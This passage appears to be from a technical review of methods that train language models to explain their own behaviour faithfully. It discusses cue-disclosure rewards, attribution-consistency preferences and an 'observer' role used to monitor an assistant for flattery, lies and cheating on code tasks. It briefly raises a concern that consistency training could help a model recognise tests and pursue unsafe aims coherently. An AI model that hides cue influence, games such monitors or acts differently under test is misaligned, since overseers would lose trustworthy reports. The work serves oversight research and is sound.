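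Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for this kind of training. They argue that ordinary training misses contradictions between replies because it scores each reply separately. They propose rewarding consistency across replies, and distinguish self-description, which brings explanations closer to behaviour, from self-alignment, which brings behaviour closer to explanations. They also warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent these, they propose combining the reward with ordinary training objectives or regularising against drift from the original model.

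### Labels built by erasing words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, to explain how they classify short texts. They blanked out each word $w$ of a text $x$ in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's own answer $\hat y$ fell:

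$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus w})$$

The target explanation was based on the word with the largest fall. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the target is "hate" in the attribution style and the sentence with "hate" blanked out in the redaction style. In the counterfactual style, the target is "I love waking up early", where the model supplied the new word. Doi and colleagues computed these targets once, before training, so the targets describe the base model throughout training.

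Doi and colleagues use Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check, which an explanation passes if the edit it implies changes the model's answer. These are the pass rates of the 13B model on the sentiment of tweets:

| Style | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| Redaction | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 | 0.270 | 0.595 |

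Training on explanations raised the agreement rate by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292. Across two models, three tasks and three styles, it raised the rate in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct answers lowered the rate in 12 of the 18 and raised it by more than 0.01 in only two.

Models that are better at a task tend to explain themselves more faithfully, but greater skill at the task cannot account for the gains. Training on correct answers raised the 13B model's accuracy on tweets from 71% to 90% without improving its explanations. This doesn't show that the targets have to describe the model being trained, though, because "hate" would be the decisive word for almost any classifier. Training on another model's targets would test whether those work as well.

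The pass rates look low partly because often no single word decides the answer. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, only 30.4% of the attribution targets for the 13B model passed the test themselves. With two possible labels, that is about the most any one-word explanation could achieve, because if erasing some word flips the answer, erasing the most influential word does too. The trained model's 25.5% is therefore roughly 84% of what was possible before training.

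However, training may have moved that ceiling. After training on attribution targets, the 13B model's accuracy rose on tweets but fell from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs and from 82% to 60% on news topics. Doi and colleagues say that the changes in accuracy were not significant and that the remaining accuracy was sufficient for their test. But if the model became less confident, its answers may be easier to flip with a one-word edit, which would raise its pass rate without better explanations. Conversely, training on correct answers may have lowered the pass rate by making the model more confident. Repeating the erasures on the trained models would show how many of their answers can be flipped by erasing one word.

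Doi and colleagues address the worry that the model learned a fixed trick, and their results make a memorised word list unlikely. After training on tweets, the model named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. Its pass rate also rose by 0.044 on news and 0.072 on sentence pairs, neither of which it had trained on.

### Preferences between explanations

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the inputs that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation, as CC-SHAP does. It uses attribution methods that need less compute, which allowed a much larger dataset, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. The dataset covers more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations from 8- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models.

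For each question, the model gives an answer and then writes five explanations of it. An attribution method estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. One method, LIME, hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the effects. The other, layer integrated gradients, adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Admoni and colleagues then rank the $m$ words by contribution and compute the Spearman correlation

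$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between word $j$'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. If two of four words swap neighbouring places, the correlation is 0.8.

The explanation with the highest correlation becomes the preferred one, $e^+$, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one, $e^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

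$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_M(e^+)}{p_{M_0}(e^+)}-\beta \log\frac{p_M(e^-)}{p_{M_0}(e^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. This raises the probability of the preferred explanation relative to the rejected one, measured against the base model $M_0$. The preferences all come from the base model, with no update during training.

Admoni and colleagues tested the trained model in two roles. In one, it only explained answers that the base model had given. In the other, it gave the answers as well. These are mean correlations on commonsense questions, multiplied by 100:

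| Model and attribution method | Base model does both | Trained model explains | Trained model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LIME | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| 3B, LIME | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 |
| 8B, gradients | 42.52 | 42.65 | 43.66 |
| 3B, gradients | 36.72 | 37.17 | 41.90 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The paper's reported 13% improvement for the 8B model with LIME is a rise of 2.4 points on this scale. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred explanations alone sharply lowered the same score, to 10.68, and Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs the contrast with rejected explanations.

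The middle column, where the trained model only explains, helps separate changes in the explanations from changes in the answers. For the 8B model with LIME, about 85% of the gain appears there. For the 3B model, nearly all of the gain appears only when the trained model also answers, even though the preferences were between explanations. On questions from another dataset, the 8B model's score fell slightly, from 19.46 to 18.30, when it explained the base model's answers, but rose to 21.58 when it explained its own. Accuracy on the training tasks changed by at most 1.5%, so the answers stayed about as good even though the words they depended on changed.

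Admoni and colleagues credit the shared weights with bringing the two sets of attributions into agreement. Some of the difference could also come from a mismatch, since the middle column compares attributions from two different models. Testing the remaining combination, in which the base model explains the trained model's answers, would help distinguish these two causes.

Whether an explanation counts as consistent also depends on the attribution method. Training with LIME mostly failed to improve the gradient score, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues reply that the methods capture different kinds of importance. They also found that cosine similarity improved even though it wasn't a training target, which they take as evidence that the model wasn't exploiting quirks of one method. But cosine similarity is computed from the same attribution numbers, so the same quirks would affect it. On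 10,880 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random orderings of five explanations would agree just as often.

### Rewards for mentioning a cue

Cheah and Siegel reward the explanation's text instead. They insert a cue into a question, either a random word or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The cue always favours a wrong option. The model answers and then explains. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions a cue that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares 16 explanations per prompt. Half of the cues in the data change the answer, so a model that always mentions the cue gets an average reward of only 0.5.

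Their measure is phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention:

| Model and cue | Test questions, before | After | New tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

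With balanced data and equally common errors of both kinds, a phi of 0.664 means the explanation is right about the cue 83% of the time, which is a large improvement. Transfer to new tasks is much less reliable than the 0.691 suggests, because the other three scores are 0.246 or lower and the random-word models show no clear gain.

According to Cheah and Siegel's results table, training Llama on random words barely raised its phi on opinions, from 0.038 to 0.057. Cheah and Siegel also see a hint of a general rule because Llama seemed to transfer what it learned from random words to opinions, and they cite a phi of 0.178 for this. The table gives that figure for transfer from opinions to random words.

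They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on a yes-or-no question about whether the cue had changed the answer. These models learned to answer the question but still failed to mention the cue in ordinary explanations. Reinforcement learning made explanations shorter, especially those that mentioned no cue, which reduces false mentions but gives readers less information. They found no sign that models were copying the question to ensure they mentioned the cue.

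The influence labels come from the initial model and stay fixed. The reward applies only to explanations, but Cheah and Siegel acknowledge that the answers may still have drifted toward the old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. They did not measure this drift. They also describe the evaluation inconsistently. In one passage, they compare the explanations with the trained model's current answers, which would make phi resemble Self. In the limitations section, they say they used the original answers, which would make it resemble Orig. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.664 was computed from the trained model's answers or the initial model's.

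### Rewards for predictable reasoning

Hase and Potts train a model's chain of thought. One round of their counterfactual simulation training works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Show a second model, the simulator, the first question with its reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the second answer.
3. Have the simulator predict again without seeing the reasoning.
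4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it until the simulator gets it right, in up to ten attempts.
5. Train toward reasoning that leads to correct predictions and away from reasoning that does not.

With $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, and leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the loss is

$$-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;0.4\,R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

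Plus signs mark a pair that passes, and minus signs mark a pair that fails. The weight $R$ is 5 when seeing the reasoning changes whether the simulator's prediction is correct. Training runs for up to six rounds with new outputs each round, so the targets reflect changes in the model after a delay.

On four datasets with planted cues, the G-mean of a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose by 31 to 48 points. Rewriting reached a given score in about a fifth of the time needed by reinforcement learning alone, and generalised better to new cues. The method worked poorly on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues favouring an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one, even though the model had fitted the training examples perfectly.

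Gains were also small on more general questions, where a language model writes a variation on the original, for example by changing the evidence or asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by at most about 2 points, and it did not rise at all on MMLU. A further experiment suggests that gains were small because a model can hardly explain the effect of a change it can't foresee. When Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, the trained model guessed which cue might appear there and discussed that one, which didn't help if the guess was wrong. The hint question avoids this problem by naming the change.

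Comparing the two simulators shows whether predictions improved because of changes in the model's reasoning or in its answers. With planted cues, predictions made without the reasoning stayed about as accurate as before, so the gains came from the reasoning. On two of the four datasets with general variations, predictions improved even without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become easier to guess.

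Hase and Potts also tracked how often cues changed the model's answers. The loss trains the answer along with the reasoning, and the most heavily weighted examples are mostly ones in which the model followed the cue. Training on them can therefore teach the model to follow cues more often as well as to report doing so. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate at which cues changed answers roughly constant in sufficiently large models. Higher weights can raise that rate, while lower weights can reduce it and also improve the monitor's accuracy. A constant rate is good evidence against a general change in behaviour, though cues could now be influencing the answers to different questions.

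Because the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can also help produce the answer. When asked whether eating a husband's donut was wrong, the trained model reasoned that the answer was yes, wrote that it would defer to the user's opinion, and answered no. That statement may be faithful because the model then acted on it, which is different from reporting how it would have reached the answer before training.

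### Choosing which side to train

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, control the direction explicitly. The model gives an explanation $e$ in reply to a question $q$ about its behaviour and, separately, a response $b$ to an ordinary input $x$. A function $c(e,b)$ scores how well the explanation predicts the response. Reinforcement learning raises the average score by following the gradient

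$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(e,b)\,\big(\nabla\log p(b\mid x)+\nabla\log p(e\mid q)\big)\big]$$

The first term changes behaviour and the second changes explanations, so keeping only the first or only the second gives behaviour training or explanation training, respectively. Both samples come from the current model at every update, so the targets stay up to date.

In the first experiment, a model learned to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with a different probability of heads. It was told the probabilities for 50 of them. On another 40, explanation training rewarded it for stating a probability under which its own flips were likely. On the last 10, which it had only learned to flip, the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained instead on the true probabilities of the 40 coins did no better, at 0.62.

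The coins can also be used to check whether the model changed its behaviour to fit its explanations. If it had, its statements would match its flips but not the true probabilities. On the last 10 coins, the statements' $R^2$ with the true probabilities was 0.63, practically the same as with the flips, so most of the change must have been in the explanations.

The second experiment concerned rules for refusing requests. Explanation training raised the accuracy with which another model could use the stated rules to predict refusals from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training instead made the model follow its rules, and cut its failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Here the model judged whether responses fitted the rules by playing several jurors with different ethical outlooks. The jurors may share the model's blind spots,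 so the separate model's predictions are the stronger evidence.

An auditor would want the first kind of training, while a developer might want the second. In a position paper, Pres and colleagues consider the objection that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise tests and pursue unsafe aims coherently. They reply that consistent models should be easier to oversee, but that developers would still need to test for deception.

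### Measuring the movement

Task accuracy is a poor measure of whether behaviour moved. A model can change many answers and keep the same accuracy, or start following different cues while answering plain questions exactly as before. Scoring old and new explanations against both old and new behaviour would be more informative. With invented figures:

| | Behaviour before training | Behaviour after training |
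|---|---|---|
| Explanations before training | 30% | 45% |
| Explanations after training | 60% | 80% |

Agreement rose from 30% to 80%. The left-hand column shows that the new explanations match the original behaviour 30 points more often than the old ones did. The top row shows that behaviour also moved toward the old explanations, raising agreement with them by 15 points. If the best fixed explanation, such as "unchanged" every time, gained as much on the new behaviour, the more likely cause of that 15-point rise is that behaviour became simpler.

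The bottom row contains Orig and Self. Self can therefore exceed Orig because the model changed its answers to fit its explanations, and the two scores alone can't rule this out. Admoni and colleagues measured three of the four combinations for their attribution scores. Measuring the fourth requires no further training, only the original model's saved explanations and a new set of labels from the trained model.

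## Tests on unscripted behaviour and on monitoring tasks

Most of the gains in agreement so far come from tasks in which researchers planted a single cue and knew what to look for. Users want explanations of behaviour that nobody planned, and skill with planted cues may not carry over to such behaviour. Hase and Potts reported gains of 31 to 48 points with planted cues but only about 2 on more general questions. Guo and colleagues call their setting deliberately narrow and leave open whether broader explanation training would work as well.

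### Finding causes in real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues search for causes instead of planting them. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 10 or 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag surprising behaviour.
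3. Let the investigator edit the prompt 5 to 15 times, measuring after each edit how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

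Further edits suggested that the parameter names influenced Gemma's answers more than the arithmetic did. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was about 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do lowered the error rate only from 87% to 73%. The rest of the script made no difference, since Gemma was still wrong about 93% of the time when given the function alone.

The labels come from measured rates rather than the investigator's opinion, so a weak investigator may find less interesting behaviour but does not make the labels wrong. The labels are expensive compared with hint labels, which take two short runs each. An investigation for training data cost about $0.90, and the 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 in total.

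### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to claims that a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Each investigation of a behaviour supplied up to four such claims, half of them true. The larger model had investigated itself, so its gains could not have come from copying a stronger investigator.

They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In some cases the user gave an opinion about a personal conflict, and in others a cue pointed to an exam answer. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, and the question was whether it would have given the same answer anyway. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to write the investigator's full explanation, then asked why they had given their answers and checked whether they credited the hint. Half of the hints had mattered,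 so always giving the same verdict scores 50%. The error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report give these accuracies:

| Model and hint | Yes-or-no prediction, before | After | Open explanation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 54% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 50% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 67.5% | 70.5% |

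Yes-or-no prediction improved in all four cases. The best result was 86.5%, compared with 77.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts. Even after training, the larger model rarely answered yes and identified only 11% of the opinions that had mattered.

Accuracy understates what the larger model learned. The model improved considerably more by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC does not depend on the model's threshold for answering yes, and its chance level is 0.5.

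There are two reasons for caution about this transfer. First, Karvonen and colleagues put the hint questions into the same template as the training claims, so the models saw new cues in a familiar question format. Second, a model that knows the exam answers can use them to guess whether a hint changed its choice, because a hinted option it would have chosen anyway is probably right and one it chose because of the hint is probably wrong. The opinions don't allow this shortcut, and they produced both the largest gain and the smallest.

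Both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new investigations, some of which covered simulated conversations written by an automated auditing tool. They did slightly better than Opus when Karvonen and colleagues included the claims they had filtered out of the main test. Most of this lead came from behaviour with only a vague cause, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. A general habit of the model may be easier to learn from thousands of examples than to infer from one transcript. Other models may also be able to learn such habits, and another model trained on the same claims did equally well.

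All these labels describe the original model, so the results are closer to Orig scores than to Self scores. The two scores should be nearly the same only for the version trained with a KL penalty.

### Open explanations

Averaged over both kinds of hint, the larger model's accuracy at crediting the hint in an open explanation rose from 0.59 to 0.68 with training, compared with 0.64 for Opus. Most of the gain came from hints that gave the user's opinion. The smaller model did not improve. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterward, it credited the opinion about equally often whether or not it had mattered (84% of cases where it had, 82% where it had not).

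Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits in new investigations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations often described specific effects that were wrong. Strong predictors can already infer a lot from the transcript, so confident errors in the explanations hurt them more than the explanations help. This is a poor result for oversight, where a strong model would often be reading the explanations.

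The test may be too strict, since an explanation can be correct without covering the particular edit. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at behaviour with one clear trigger, which the trained models named more often than the untrained ones. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline generated both the training explanations and the reference answers. For now, asking a model about a specific edit works better than asking it why it behaved as it did.

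### Other kinds of question

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, varied the form of the question across nine tasks, including predicting a whole response, estimating how often a feature will appear in the model's code, and choosing which of three edits is most likely to change its answer. From the model's score they subtract that of a predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies, so always giving the most common reply earns no credit.

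Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these tasks improved the average scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Training on one task often helped with others, but not reliably. In a harder version, the models learned to predict how a judge would score the rest of a long conversation after an edit. This training raised two models' average scores on the original tasks but lowered Qwen3-8B's. Supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly between tasks, which is a reason to doubt that Karvonen and colleagues' models would have done as well on hint questions in an unfamiliar format.

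Zeng and colleagues score each trained model against its own current behaviour, as in a Self score, so the improvement applies to the models as they are after training. They do not report an Orig score. Nearly all the training labels came from the initial model, and rebuilding them periodically during training made no significant difference. Geiping's argument for fresh labels implies that this should help, but Zeng and colleagues used LoRA adapters and expected the models' behaviour to change little, so few labels may have gone out of date.

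### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies this kind of training to monitoring. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Both roles use the same weights, but the observer's training rewards only accuracy, while the assistant's also rewards pleasing users.

The observer learned from 44,900 examples. In about half of them, it received a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. In the rest, the assistant had instructions to show some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the reply without access to those instructions. Later, reinforcement learning, partly on data from Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, trained it to reason before answering. This raised its score with reasoning from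 0.719 to 0.823, but it scored higher when it answered immediately.

The test covered five kinds of problem, including flattery, lies and cheating on programming tasks. Without reasoning, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907. GLM-5.3, a larger outside model that only read the transcripts, scored 0.828, and asking the original assistant about its behaviour gave 0.776.

The researchers trained two other models on the same data about Qwen. Inkling-Small scored 0.684, although the learning-rate sweep in the appendix shows a best score of 0.663 for it, and Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.647. The researchers take the gap between these scores and Qwen's as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights gives the observer privileged access.

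The gap is too large to attribute to privileged access alone. Both models did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour. They were also close to chance at spotting replies in which the assistant claimed to be human or to have run code. Anyone can detect these claims by reading the reply, and GLM-5.3 did so almost perfectly. The training evidently failed to make the two models competent monitors, so their results are little evidence of how well a good outsider could do. The study also did not test Qwen as an observer of one of the other models.

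### Distillation as regularisation

Because the two roles share weights, training the observer can change the assistant. To limit this drift, the researchers alternated observer training with on-policy distillation. The model in training answers ordinary prompts, the original model computes how probable it finds each successive token of those answers, and training moves the new model's probabilities toward the original's. In its usual form, this minimises

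$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{p_{M_0}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The distillation penalty is the KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from Guo and colleagues' penalty. Their version averages over the base model's answers and so mainly penalises the loss of old behaviour, whereas distillation averages over the current model's answers and mainly penalises new behaviour that the base model would rarely have shown. In the earlier example, where the probability of B fell from 90% to 45% and that of C rose from 10% to 55%, the distillation penalty is 0.63 and Guo and colleagues' penalty is 0.45.

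The choice of prompts probably matters more than the order. Guo and colleagues apply their penalty to the same kind of question the model has to explain, whereas the observer study applies distillation to a general set of prompts. This restrains behaviour on the monitoring tasks less directly.

The retrained assistant kept most of its abilities. Its score without reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 66.8% to 64.1%. But its behaviour drifted. When it answered 120 of the training prompts again, only 70% of the labels about predicted behaviour and 34% of those about hidden traits still applied. The 34% figure overstates the drift, because each hidden-trait label described one particular reply and might not have fitted another reply from the original model either. The 70% figure is a better measure, because each prediction label was meant to fit at least four of five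 original replies. The median length of replies to the prediction prompts also fell, from 178 to 140 words.

### The observer and the retrained assistant

The 0.907 comes from transcripts of the original assistant. The researchers also collected new transcripts from the retrained assistant, built new labels for them and ran the tests again:

| Method | Original assistant | Retrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
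| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations | 0.796 | 0.849 |
| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The observer's descriptions of the current assistant were no more accurate than its descriptions of the original one. GLM-5.3 did slightly better on the new transcripts, so they were probably not harder to judge. The researchers suggest that the observer may have lost a little accuracy because its training examples came from the original assistant. But a difference of 0.008 is small, especially since one of the five tests has only 40 items.

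In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, explanations fitted the current model better than the model that had supplied the labels. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they use different measures. Self and Orig score the same explanations, while the observer's two scores come from different transcripts. The observer also sees the assistant's answer, which tells it part of what the old assistant did, while Guo and colleagues' models have to work out both answers themselves. When the question is whether the assistant lied about being human, the observer can tell from the reply, whichever version wrote it.

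The separate role is a less likely reason for the difference. The researchers also trained the assistant to answer the same questions about itself in the first person, without an observer. It scored 0.877 on the original assistant's transcripts and 0.872 on its own new ones, so it showed no lead for current behaviour either. Adapter rank could matter more. Both versions used rank 32, and Guo and colleagues found no lead for Self at ranks up to 80.

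The observer study already contains most of what a direct comparison would need. The researchers checked whether each version of the assistant gave in to the user's opinion on 3,500 stories of personal conflict. The retrained assistant had clearly stopped giving in on about 134 stories and started on about 30. The researchers could ask the observer to predict the assistant's answer on these 164 stories without showing it that answer, then count how many predictions match each version. If the predictions favoured the retrained assistant as strongly as Guo and colleagues' model did on Hint-MMLU, about 130 would match the retrained version and 34 the earlier one.
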